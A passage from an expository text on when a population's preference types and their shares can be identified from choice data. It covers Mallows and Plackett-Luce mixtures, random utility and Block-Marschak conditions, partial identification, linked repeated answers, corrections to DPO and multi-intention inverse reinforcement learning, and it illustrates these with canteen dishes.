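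Opposed groups are visible in these rankings even though their two-way choices cancel out. Suppose half of the visitors have the central ranking soup, salad, pasta, the other half have the reverse, and φ is ½ for both. Every two-way choice then splits evenly, but the two central rankings each appear 21.4% of the time and the other four each appear 14.3%. If everyone were indifferent, all six would appear equally often.

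According to Zhang and colleagues' review, Awasthi and coauthors proved in 2014 that a mixture of two Mallows types is unique, and Liu and Moitra extended the result in 2018 to any fixed number of types. With Plackett-Luce types, a change in the types' shares can offset a change in how much they like soup, as in the two soup populations. A Mallows type has no separate strength for soup. Its central ranking is one of finitely many, and only φ can vary continuously.

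There must still be enough options, and two are too few if φ is unknown. With two dishes and φ = ½, a visitor chooses the dish that comes first in their central ranking two thirds of the time. If visitors choose soup 60% of the time, 80% of them must rank soup first. But if the manager doesn't know φ, the same 60% also fits a population in which 60% rank soup first and nobody makes mistakes.

The stronger result also depends on a more restrictive model. A Mallows type is as likely to swap its two favourite dishes as its two least favourite, if the rest of the ranking stays the same. Someone who has a clear favourite and is indifferent among the rest doesn't match this pattern, though a single Plackett-Luce type can represent them. If many people are like this, a Mallows mixture may need extra types to fit one group of visitors, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that those types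 exist.

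## What can be recovered without assuming a formula for choice errors?

The theorems on Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows types assume a formula for how people's choices vary. The random utility model, which Block and Marschak introduced around 1960, assumes no such formula. It describes a population only by the share of people who hold each strict ranking of the options, and these shares can take any values that add up to 100%. Each person picks the option on the menu that they rank highest. Error-free answers alone gave a minimum number of rankings, but exact choice percentages may also reveal how common each ranking is.

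The model can still describe people who make mistakes. Under Plackett-Luce, drawing all the balls from the bag produces a ranking. If someone draws a new ranking before every choice and follows it, they pick each option exactly as often as the formula predicts. Every Plackett-Luce mixture can therefore be described as a population of rankings. If each person gives only one answer, a 10% share for a ranking may come from people who always hold it or from people who happened to hold it when they answered.

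### Which two-way percentages fit some population

Some combinations of percentages can't come from any population of rankings. For three options A, B and C, the shares of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to between 1 and 2. This requirement, called the triangle condition, holds because every ranking agrees with one or two of these preferences. Agreeing with all three or with none would form a cycle.

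In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give the example of a university advisor who repeatedly chooses between pairs of meeting places. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. A mixture of rankings can produce these choices even though the majority choices form a cycle, because the three proportions add up to exactly 2, the most such a mixture allows. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest place, so her ranking is A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third.

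The other advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%, which adds up to 2.1. At most 10% of this advisor's rankings can put B above A, and at most 10% can put C above B, so at least 80% must be A, B, C. That leaves at most 20% with C above A, so no set of rankings can produce the observed 30%.

The test is lenient, since three percentages drawn at random, with all values equally likely, would pass it two thirds of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets that combined the answers of many participants, some from studies designed to provoke cyclical choices. In twelve of them, no population of rankings fits the percentages exactly, and four of these violations were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. But people who choose at random also pass the test, so these results are weak evidence that anyone has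 a stable ranking.

For up to five options, if every triangle condition holds, some population fits the pooled answers. Larger sets need further conditions. *A Note on Small Linear-Ordering Polytopes* (Reinelt, 1993) lists all 910 conditions for six options and reports at least 87,472 for seven. Reinelt considers it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete list for every number of options.

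Suppose a canteen sells three soups and three salads, with each set numbered 1 to 3. Every visitor prefers each soup to the two salads with different numbers, and visitors split evenly on all other pairs. These percentages satisfy every triangle condition. But a visitor who prefers salad 1 to soup 1 must rank soup 2 above salad 1, salad 1 above soup 1, and soup 1 above salad 2, and so must prefer soup 2 to salad 2. By the same argument, that visitor prefers soup 3 to salad 3. Each visitor can therefore prefer at most one salad to the soup with the same number, so the shares of visitors with that preference, added across the three pairs, can't exceed 100%, yet here they add up to 150%.

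### Choices from every menu

If people also choose from larger menus, a single formula gives all the conditions. Suppose the manager wants to know how many visitors rank both soup and salad above pasta, and pasta above rice. The answer is

P(pasta from pasta and rice) − P(pasta from soup, pasta and rice) − P(pasta from salad, pasta and rice) + P(pasta from all four).

The calculation starts with everyone who prefers pasta to rice. It subtracts those who would still choose pasta if soup were added to the menu, and those who would still choose it if salad were added instead. Visitors who would choose pasta from all four dishes are subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once.

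For any option x on a menu A, the general formula is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P(x from B),

where the sum covers every menu B that contains all of A, and |B∖A| is the number of extra options in B. The result is the share of people who rank everything outside A above x, and x above everything else in A. A share can't be negative, so every q(x, A) must be at least zero. These are the Block-Marschak conditions. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, credits Jean-Claude Falmagne with the first proof, in 1978, that they are also sufficient. If none of these terms is negative, some population of rankings fits all the choices.

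Adding an option can therefore never make another option more popular. If 30% of diners choose steak over chicken but 50% choose steak once frog's legs are also available, the corresponding term is 30% − 50% = −20%.

Other violations are harder to notice. Suppose 50% of visitors choose pasta when the only alternative is rice, 40% when soup is added, 40% when salad is added instead, and 20% when both are added. Every addition makes pasta less popular, but 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 is −0.1. Soup and salad each draw 10% of visitors away from pasta, so together they can draw away at most 20%, not the 30% that pasta loses here.

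With three options, the terms also determine what share of the population has each ranking. For example, q(salad, {salad, pasta}) is the share of visitors with the ranking soup, salad, pasta, and the other five shares follow in the same way. In Liang's example of three people, the middle ranking stayed hidden, but the example used only which choices occurred. The exact percentage of people choosing each option from each menu would reveal that ranking as well.

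### Four options are enough for ambiguity

The letters a, b, c and d stand for soup, salad, pasta and rice, so abcd is the ranking with soup first and rice last. Two populations each consist of two equal groups.

| Population | Half of the visitors | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | abcd | badc |
| Second | abdc | bacd |

Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998, and it has the same structure as the earlier example of four chatbot replies. In both examples, the two populations have no ranking in common but give the same percentages on every menu, so they are observationally equivalent.

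The choices again leave open whether the visitors who prefer soup to salad are the ones who prefer pasta to rice. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, compare this to knowing the row and column totals of a table but not its cells:

| | Pasta over rice | Rice over pasta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup over salad | x | 50% − x | 50% |
| Salad over soup | 50% − x | x | 50% |

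Any x from 0 to 50% fits. It is 50% in the first population and 0 in the second.

### When the population is unique

Turansick shows that this is essentially the only way uniqueness can fail. He represents each ranking as a path that starts at the full menu and removes the favourite remaining dish at each step until the menu is empty. The term q(x, A) is the share of people who reach menu A and remove x next. In Fishburn's example, everyone reaches the menu of pasta and rice, half by removing soup and then salad, and half by removing salad and then soup. From there, half of all people remove pasta first and the other half remove rice first. The percentages determine how many people take each route into this menu and each route out of it, but not how many take each combination of the two.

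His theorem says that the population is unique unless it contains two rankings that

- have the same set of options at the top, but in a different order, and
- also order the remaining options differently.

Each part must contain at least two options, so the problem can't occur with fewer than four options. Uniqueness depends only on which rankings are present, not on how common they are. If there are four or more options and every ranking has some supporters, the population is never unique.

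Caradonna and Turansick prove more generally that a series of swaps can turn any population into any other with the same choice percentages. Each swap takes two equally large groups whose rankings have the same options at the top, in any order, and exchanges the lower parts of their rankings. This leaves every choice percentage unchanged. For example, three equal groups with rankings abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe produce the same choice percentages as three with abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. Turning the first population into the second takes two swaps. The first swap exchanges the last four places of abcdef and baefcd, which gives abefcd and bacdef. The second exchanges the last two places of bacdef and cdbafe, which gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

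The manager can still learn a good deal. The Block-Marschak terms give, for every dish, the share of people who rank any particular set of dishes above it. Adding these terms shows how many people rank soup first, second, third or last. But they describe a shrinking part of the population as the number of options grows, as a count of the free numbers shows:

| Options | Unknown shares of rankings | Percentages from two-way choices | Percentages from every menu |
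|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 49 |
| 6 | 719 | 15 | 129 |

With four dishes, six numbers remain unknown, because each pair of dishes that could fill the top two places has its own table with one unknown cell.

### What restores uniqueness

One approach is to assume that people differ along a single dimension. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, start with a known order of the options, such as dishes from mildest to hottest. They assume that people can be lined up so that, for each pair of dishes, preference switches at most once along the line, and only from the milder dish to the hotter one. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) applies the same idea to choices between lotteries, with people who differ only in how much they dislike risk.

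Apesteguia and colleagues prove that at most one population of this kind fits any set of choices. If 30% prefer the hotter of two dishes, they must be the 30% at the heat-loving end of the line. The percentage for each pair therefore shows where on the line that preference changes, and these places together determine the ranking at every point.

However, the analyst must know the right order and may not be able to infer it from the choices. Turansick applies the method to Fishburn's example. If the order from hottest to coldest is soup, salad, pasta, rice, the method finds the population with rankings abcd and badc. If rice is hotter than pasta instead, it finds abdc and bacd. The choices are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the order the analyst assumes.

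The assumption also limits how many different rankings a population can contain. Each pair of options can switch order only once, so there can be at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings of n options. That is seven of the 24 possible rankings for four options, and 46 of the 3.6 million for ten.

An analyst could instead list the rankings that may occur and estimate only their shares. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) writes this kind of problem as p = Mπ, where p contains the observed percentages, π the types' shares and M each type's choice probabilities. If M is invertible, the shares are identifiable. In Fishburn's example, ruling out any one of the four possible rankings would be enough to identify the shares, because one cell of the table would then be zero. But the list can contain at most one more ranking than there are free percentages, so the limit is 18 rankings for four options and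 4,098 for ten. Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, prove that the proportion of rankings an identified model can allow falls rapidly towards zero as options are added.

Another approach is to change the questions and ask people to choose between lotteries. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) shows that if people maximise expected utility, these choices uniquely identify the distribution of their preferences. Maximising expected utility means choosing the lottery whose prizes have the highest average score, weighted by their probabilities.

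Lotteries help because one choice of ticket can reveal two of the same person's preferences, which ordinary menus don't reveal together. For example, a menu might offer four tickets, each giving an even chance of two dishes: soup or pasta, soup or rice, salad or pasta, and salad or rice. A visitor who prefers soup to salad and pasta to rice picks the ticket for soup or pasta. In Fishburn's first population, half of the visitors pick that ticket and half pick salad or rice. In the second, half pick soup or rice and half pick salad or pasta.

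Full uniqueness requires a stronger assumption about how people treat risk than the ticket example, which needs only that people choose the ticket with the better prize in each half. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that uniqueness fails for several standard generalisations of expected utility. For one of them, weighted utility, uniqueness holds if everyone also prefers any lottery that shifts probability towards better prizes.

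If people rank every option without mistakes, the manager needs no such theory and can count how many slips contain each ranking. If they make random errors, the counts give only the shares of the rankings they wrote down, and different populations can produce the same counts, as the earlier soup example with three dishes showed.

### What the formulas contribute

Zhao and Xia proved that favourites from sets of two, three and four identify any two-type Plackett-Luce mixture over four or more options. Yet Plackett-Luce gives every ranking a positive probability, so by Turansick's theorem other populations of rankings always fit the same choices. The two results are compatible because the formula excludes those other populations, leaving only one. Caradonna and Turansick state that a model with a formula is identifiable if and only if no two settings of its parameters produce populations that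 swaps can turn into each other.

Suppose people choose equally often among the dishes on every menu drawn from a, b, c and d. Under a Plackett-Luce model with at most two types, this can happen only if everyone is indifferent. But twelve equal groups, each with a different firm ranking, would produce the same choices. Their rankings could be abcd and every other ranking reached from it by an even number of pairwise swaps, or they could be the remaining twelve. The choices alone therefore can't distinguish a population with no preferences from one whose members firmly disagree.

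The limit on the number of types matters as well as the formula. If each of those groups assigns the dishes strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and everyone chooses by Plackett-Luce, the choices from every menu still split evenly among its dishes, whichever twelve rankings the groups have. So for this fixed list of dishes, the formula alone doesn't identify a population that can contain twelve types.

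The same caution applies to the spiciness examples, where population Q chooses the medium dish 29.0% of the time when offered mild, medium and hot. The taste-weight model doesn't allow a firm preference for medium spice, so under that model, most of these choices come from indifferent visitors. Without assuming that model, it is possible that 29% of visitors like medium spice best.

A wrong formula will often fit the data badly, because two Plackett-Luce types over four dishes have only seven unknowns, while choices from every menu give 17 free percentages. A good fit is some evidence for the formula's predictions about those percentages, but it is not direct evidence about the six remaining numbers, which don't affect any of the percentages.

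Some assumptions restore uniqueness without adding a testable claim. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes a result by Suleymanov (2024) about populations in which, roughly, people who share the same top set order it independently of how they order the rest. If any population of rankings fits a set of choices, exactly one population of this kind does. In Fishburn's example, that population gives each of the four rankings a 25% share. Choice data could count against the independence assumption only by ruling out every population of rankings.

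### Reporting a range

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can report every population that fits the data, or the range of values that a quantity takes across those populations. With this approach, called partial identification, the range is a single value whenever the data determine the quantity exactly.

In Fishburn's example, exactly 50% of visitors prefer soup to salad. Between 0 and 50% of visitors prefer both soup to salad and pasta to rice, so among those who prefer soup to salad, the proportion who prefer pasta to rice could be anything from 0 to 100%.

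Ranges can also be narrow. Suppose everyone still prefers soup and salad to the other two dishes, but a share s prefer soup to salad and a share t prefer pasta to rice. The share x who hold both preferences must satisfy

max(0, s + t − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(s, t).

If s is 90% and t is 80%, x lies between 70% and 80%. The range of possible values is widest when opinion is evenly divided on both questions.

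When every menu splits evenly, the range for the same share depends on what the manager observes and assumes:

| Data and assumptions | Share who prefer soup to salad and pasta to rice |
|---|---|
| Two-way choices, no formula | 0 to 50% |
| Choices from every menu, no formula | 16.7% to 33.3% |
| Choices from every menu, at most two Plackett-Luce types | 25% |

Larger menus narrow the range to a third of its original width, and assuming the formula then narrows it to a single value. Reporting only the 25% hides how much of that precision comes from the formula.

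Turansick finds the largest share of the population that can have a given ranking by following that ranking's path through the diagram and taking the smallest term q(x, A) along it. With even splits over four dishes, the terms along each path are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so no ranking can have more than 1/12 (8.3%) of the population. Assigning a ranking its largest share and repeating the procedure on what remains produces a complete population that fits the data. Starting with different rankings produces different extreme cases, though Turansick leaves open whether this finds all of them.

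Bounds on other quantities come from linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value under linear constraints. The direct version needs one unknown for each ranking, so four options require 24 unknowns and ten require about 3.6 million. The calculation also assumes exact percentages from every menu. Turansick acknowledges that observing every menu is often unrealistic. Missing menus either widen the bounds or leave them unchanged.

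## How much does it help to know which answers came from the same person?

If the manager knows which answers came from the same person, they can learn much more than the pooled percentages, even without names. For example, each visitor could staple two unsigned slips together. Some data sets for training language models include an anonymous number for each annotator, which links answers in the same way.

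In the 60/40 example, suppose one dish is spicier than the other by 2, and each visitor answers the same question on two different days. In both populations, 57.6% of single answers favour the spicier dish. A visitor with taste weight β picks it both times with probability σ(2β)², which is 0.776 for a weight of +1, 0.25 for a weight of 0 and 0.014 for a weight of −1. The share of visitors who pick it twice is therefore

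in P: 0.6 × 0.776 + 0.4 × 0.014 = 47.1%

in Q: 0.2 × 0.776 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35.5%.

| Two answers by one visitor | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Spicier dish both times | 47.1% | 35.5% |
| Milder dish both times | 31.9% | 20.3% |
| One of each | 21.0% | 44.2% |

Most visitors in P have a firm taste and repeat their answer, while the indifferent visitors in Q change theirs half the time. About 20 visitors are enough to make the gap in the last row twice its standard error. The same number would be enough in the earlier case of near-opposites, with weights of +1 and −0.99, which needed about 1.2 million unlinked answers.

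### Disagreement between people and within a person

Two answers from each person are enough to measure persistent disagreement, τ, without any formula for choice errors. As before, each answer is scored +1 or −1, m is a person's average answer, and μ and τ are the average and variance of m over the population.

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be one person's two answers. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the average of Y₁ × Y₂ for that person is m × m. Averaging over the population and subtracting μ² gives the covariance of the two answers:

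Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ² = E[m²] − μ² = τ.

Saravanan and colleagues prove this identity and restate it in terms of how often answers disagree. The product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is the probability of disagreement. For two different people, the average product is μ², which gives D = (1 − μ²)/2. For one person answering twice, it is μ² + τ, which gives D = (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Therefore

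disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2.

In both P and Q, two different visitors disagree 48.8% of the time. A visitor disagrees with their own earlier answer 21.0% of the time in P and 44.2% in Q. Doubling the difference between the between-visitor and within-visitor rates gives a τ of 0.56 in P and 0.09 in Q, the same values as the taste-weight model gave.

Only some visitors have to answer twice, because the manager can estimate μ from a large anonymous pool and E[m²] from a smaller set of pairs. Saravanan and colleagues prove an error bound, which implies that about 3,500 pairs and 14,000 single answers are enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound holds for every population, so most populations need fewer answers.

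### What memory does to the estimate

The identity depends on independent errors, and people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it. Suppose a visitor copies their first answer with probability c and otherwise decides afresh. The covariance is then

τ + c(1 − τ − μ²),

which is larger than τ whenever there is any randomness to hide. If visitors in Q copied their first answer 52% of the time, their pairs of answers would match those of P exactly, and the manager would mistake a mostly indifferent population for a sharply divided one. More repeats wouldn't reveal the error if visitors kept copying. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who had soup yesterday may want a change today.

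A longer gap between the two questions makes visitors less likely to remember their first answer, but it also gives tastes time to change, so the estimate then covers only disagreement that lasts as long as the gap. Alternatively, the second question can use a different pair of dishes that also differ in spiciness by 2, so that visitors have no earlier answer to copy. This works if spiciness alone affects the choice, because each visitor then has the same probability of picking the spicier dish in both questions.

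### Letting people say they have no preference

Repeated answers from the same person can't show how many people lack a strict preference. A visitor who tosses a coin because they don't care produces the same pairs of answers as one whose preference changes at random from day to day. A third box on the form, marked "no preference", separates these cases. The share of visitors who tick it is the non-binary share, α, and the share who tick soup minus the share who tick salad is μ.

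The box also removes the need to assume that undecided people choose as if by a fair coin. In the earlier example, where the 70% of visitors who were undecided all ticked the first box, the new form would give the correct μ of −0.3. This relies on people using the box honestly, but some may tick it to avoid thinking, and others may guess rather than admit they don't care.

Abstentions don't reveal τ, however. Suppose 55% choose soup, 15% choose salad and 30% have no preference. Then μ is 0.4 and α is 0.3, but τ could be anything from 0 to 0.54. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstentions together identify all three quantities. In their simulations, a rule that used only repeats recognised persistent disagreement but confused noise with a lack of preference. A rule that used only abstentions recognised a lack of preference but confused noise with persistent disagreement. Only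 a rule that used both could reliably tell persistent disagreement, noise and a lack of preference apart.

### Correcting a single reward model

Pairs of answers can also improve a language model that has to serve everyone with one set of preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, take the average reward across people as the target. Write Δ for one person's reward difference between two replies, Δ̄ for its population average and V for its variance. Standard DPO treats the pooled probability as if it were σ(Δ̄), but the logistic function is curved, so a better approximation is

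σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V,

where σ″ is the curvature of σ. The researchers prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate V from anonymous answers. An M-estimator chooses the parameters that minimise an average loss over the data, as maximum likelihood and most machine-learning methods do. P and Q show why a consistent estimator can't exist: they have the same pooled answers but different variances, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem that almost every two-type population over five options is identifiable, because a consistent estimator would have to work for the exceptions too.

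Developers can use pairs of answers from the same person to train a model that predicts how often a person would prefer a given reply both times. Subtracting the square of the pooled probability from this prediction gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is τ/4. Dividing that variance by the squared slope of σ at Δ̄ gives an estimate of V, and the corrected formula then replaces the usual one in DPO. Shirali and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 40 possible replies arranged in a circle and three equally common types of people with different favourites. Standard DPO favoured replies near the middle type's favourite, although replies near the other two favourites had the highest average reward. The correction moved the model towards the replies with the highest average reward.

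The correction is approximate and can increase the error. In the 60/40 example with d = 1, the average score difference is 0.2 in both populations, and the uncorrected fit gives 0.185. The correction improves the estimate in Q, raising it to 0.192, but overshoots in P, where it gives 0.234. The formula accounts for the variance of people's tastes but not for their skew, and in P the effect of the skew nearly offsets that of the variance.

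Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which one person of every type judges each pair of replies. If the types are equally common and follow Bradley-Terry, the average score difference can be calculated exactly from how often everyone chooses the same reply. In the earlier example of two halves that choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, both choose A 27% of the time and both choose B 7% of the time. The logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, which is the sum of their score differences. Dividing by two gives the true average of 0.67, which the pooled answers did not give.

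But this method discards the 66% of cases where the two types disagree. The researchers prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss that depends on the replies only through the language model's probabilities must discard disagreements in this way. Developers can use all the data if they fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results, but they then have to train and store more models.

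### Why three answers are a threshold

Two answers per person determine the variance of people's choice probabilities, but they don't determine the types. Suppose there are two types and two yes-or-no questions. The five unknowns are each type's probability of answering yes to each question and the share of people who belong to the first type, but the pairs of answers give only three free percentages. With a third question, there are seven of each.

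The same threshold appears when each visitor answers a single question repeatedly. In P, with d = 2, 60% of visitors choose the spicier dish with probability 0.881 and 40% with probability 0.119. A second population, split equally between probabilities of 0.949 and 0.203, has the same average and variance, so its pairs of answers have exactly the same distribution. With three answers per visitor, the populations differ, because all three answers favour the spicier dish for 41.1% of visitors in P and 43.2% in the second population. About 2,200 visitors would have to answer three times each for that gap to be twice its standard error.

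The manager can solve for the two types directly. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the shares of visitors who pick the spicier dish once out of one, twice out of two and three times out of three. If s is the sum of the types' two probabilities and t is their product, then

M₂ = sM₁ − t and M₃ = sM₂ − tM₁.

In P, M₁, M₂ and M₃ are 0.576, 0.471 and 0.411, so s = 1 and t = 0.105. The two probabilities are the solutions of x² − sx + t = 0, which are 0.881 and 0.119. The shares then follow from the average, 0.576.

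For different questions, the general result is a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s about three-way tables. Allman and colleagues restate it for hidden types. For each question, write a matrix with one row for each type, listing the probabilities of that type's possible answers. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If K types all have positive shares, their answers to the three questions are independent within each type, and the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

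I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

then the value models and shares are unique up to relabelling.

With two types and yes-or-no questions, the three Kruskal ranks must sum to at least 6. A question's matrix has Kruskal rank 2 if the two types answer it with different probabilities, and 1 if they don't. Three linked answers are therefore enough whenever the types differ on all three questions. Unlinked two-way choices can't recover two types with exactly opposite preferences, or an indifferent type alongside one with preferences. Both cases meet the condition for linked answers as long as any type with preferences scores the two options in each question differently.

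The third answer helps narrow down what the two types could be. Suppose the manager sorts the sheets into two piles by that answer and makes a table of the other two answers for each pile. The piles contain the types in different proportions, but each type's answers to the first two questions follow the same pattern in both. Many pairs of types could fit one table, but the manager can rule out any that don't also fit the other.

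### How many answers do more types need?

Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to more types by combining answers into three groups, much as the proof for full rankings split each ranking into three parts. If each person answers five yes-or-no questions, two of the answers together have four possible values, two others also have four, and the last has two. For four types this gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is exactly the 2K + 2 required. In general, K types are generically identifiable from

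2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

yes-or-no answers per person, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

| Number of types | Linked answers that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 |
| 5 to 8 | 7 |
| 9 to 16 | 9 |

For three types, the minimum is five answers, because four leave infinitely many solutions in Goodman's example. For larger numbers of types, fewer answers may be enough. The number of answers needed grows slowly with the number of types because each extra question doubles the number of possible answer sheets.

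The result assumes that the analyst knows the number of types, and it allows exceptions of measure zero. One exception is asking the same question every time. If each person answers it five times, the only useful data are the percentages of people who favour soup zero to five times, and five of these six percentages are free to vary. Four types have seven unknowns (four probabilities and three shares), so they need at least seven repeats, although five different questions are generically enough. A questionnaire about a single feature may have a similar problem, because the theorem assumes that each type's probability can vary freely from question to question, which it can't in a taste-weight model. Varied questions are therefore better for finding types, although repeating a question is better for separating persistent disagreement from noise.

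### Methods that use the links

Linked answers also make fast algorithms possible. In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, Oh and Shah record each person's answer to a question as +1 or −1, with 0 for a question the person didn't receive. They multiply each person's answers to every pair and every triple of questions, then average the products across people. These averages depend on each type's typical answers and its share of the population, and tensor decomposition estimates both from the averages. A second algorithm then turns each type's choice probabilities into scores.

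The method needs at least three answers from each person, because it multiplies answers to three different questions. It can also work with fewer people if each one answers more questions. In an example with two equal types, Oh and Shah's bound on the number of people is inversely proportional to the number of questions each person answers, so the total number of answers stays about the same.

Their conditions exclude some populations that Kruskal's theorem covers. They require the types' lists of average answers to be linearly independent. This rules out exact opposites, whose lists differ only in sign, and any indifferent type, whose list contains only zeros. The algorithm's guarantee therefore applies to neither P nor Q, even though three linked answers contain enough information to identify both.

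*Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) shows how to recover each type's ranking from groups of linked two-way choices, adding one dish at a time, when people make no errors. Once the analyst knows how each type ranks n − 1 dishes, n − 1 groups of choices are enough to find where at least one type places the next dish. The analyst then subtracts that type from the data and repeats the procedure for the rest.

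Another approach is to sort people by type first, then fit the value models. How well this works depends on how different the types are. In P, someone who knew both value models could assign a visitor to the right type 88% of the time from one answer with d = 2, 96% from three and 99% from five. In Q, three answers give only 84% accuracy, slightly better than the 80% from labelling everyone indifferent. Opposed groups are the easiest to separate when answers are linked, although they are the hardest to detect in pooled two-way choices.

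In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) group people who have each compared only some of the options. They first give each person a net score for each option, which is the number of times the person chose it minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who prefers soup to salad, soup to pasta and pasta to salad gives soup a net score of 2, pasta 0 and salad −2. With 50 dishes, this reduces 1,225 possible answers per person, most of them missing, to 50 much less noisy net scores. They then group people with similar net scores and fit one Bradley-Terry model to each group. They prove that putting a few people in the wrong group only slightly reduces the accuracy of the fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

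If the numbers of people and options are similar, the paper's theorem requires each person to answer roughly r² questions, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the number of options, where r is the number of types. This shows how the requirement grows, but not how many questions to ask in practice. For 10,000 people of two types and 100 options, the theorem's constants would require about 400,000 comparisons per person, although there are only 4,950 pairs. The analysis also assumes types of equal size with scores drawn at random. The paper's numerical experiments are better evidence that the method is useful, and they confirm that sorting by net scores works better than sorting by the raw answers.

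### Demonstrations as linked choices

A record of someone's behaviour also links many choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward function from such records, called demonstrations or trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of situations and the action taken in each, and usually reflects one goal. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who is trying to reach a shop safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another.

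They assume that the reward for an action is a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose better actions more often but not always. Their algorithm uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a mixture when the labels are missing. It starts with random reward weights for K intentions and repeats two steps:

1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability of each intention. This is proportional to the intention's current share multiplied by the probability that it gives to every action in the trajectory.
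2. Update the shares, and refit each intention's reward weights with every trajectory weighted by its probability of having that intention.

The links help because step 1 multiplies together the probabilities of a driver's actions. Suppose one intention gives each action a probability of 0.6 and another gives each a probability of 0.5. A single action is weak evidence, but a trajectory of 20 actions is 38 times as likely under the first intention.

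Long trajectories can still be ambiguous, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In one of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' examples, someone crosses a grid by a shortest path that avoids every puddle. They may dislike puddles, or they may have picked one of many equally short paths by chance. The algorithm selects the explanation that makes the observed path most likely, so it infers a dislike of puddles.

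The algorithm also needs K in advance and can settle on a poor solution if its starting point is bad. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which doesn't fix the number of reward functions beforehand. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) improves the starting point by first grouping demonstrations with similar features. Neither change guarantees that only one set of intentions fits the data.

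### How many repeats does a ranking by average score need?

Sometimes the analyst only wants to rank options by their average score and doesn't need the types. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem for rankings of language models. Each user compares the same two models on the same task d times. Users' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of randomness, and their scores can differ in any way within the range 0 to 1.

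If a user picks A with probability p, the score difference (setting the randomness parameter to 1) is

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k,

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The quantity p^k is the probability that k answers by the same user all favour A, so anyone with k linked answers can estimate the corresponding term. With d answers per user, the first d terms are available. For the two halves that choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the sum is 0.20 with one answer, 0.37 with three and 0.59 with ten, and the true average is 0.67.

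A second answer only rescales the estimate from the first, because p² − (1 − p)² equals p − (1 − p). It takes a third answer to add new information to this sum. For some populations, then, the variance that two answers reveal doesn't help estimate the average, which fits the mixed results of the correction to DPO.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per user, d, grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference between two models' average scores. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so this many repeats are enough. Aiyer and Shao show that this many are also necessary by constructing two populations whose choice probabilities have the same average when raised to any whole power up to d. No analysis of d answers per user can distinguish the two populations, yet their average scores rank the models in opposite orders.

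Averaging maximum-likelihood estimates of each user's score difference is the obvious method, but it is much less efficient. If the true difference is 1, the largest allowed, errors can only lower the estimate, and adding users doesn't remove this bias. The number of repeats therefore has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε². Aiyer and Shao's best method chooses at random how many of a user's answers to use, usually very few, and gives the later terms more weight because it rarely reaches them. In one simulation it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per user on average, although a few users had to supply many more.

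Many platforms don't collect even this much. LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on replies from two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, or fewer than three per user on average. Most of those votes probably concerned different prompts or models rather than repeating an earlier comparison. The theorem also requires independent errors, and a user's errors might not be independent if they remembered their earlier vote on the same two replies.

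### When one person's answers are enough

With enough answers from one person, the analyst can fit that person's value model without data from others. The analyst can then find the types and their shares by fitting everyone separately and counting how many people have each set of preferences, even when two types have exactly opposite preferences.

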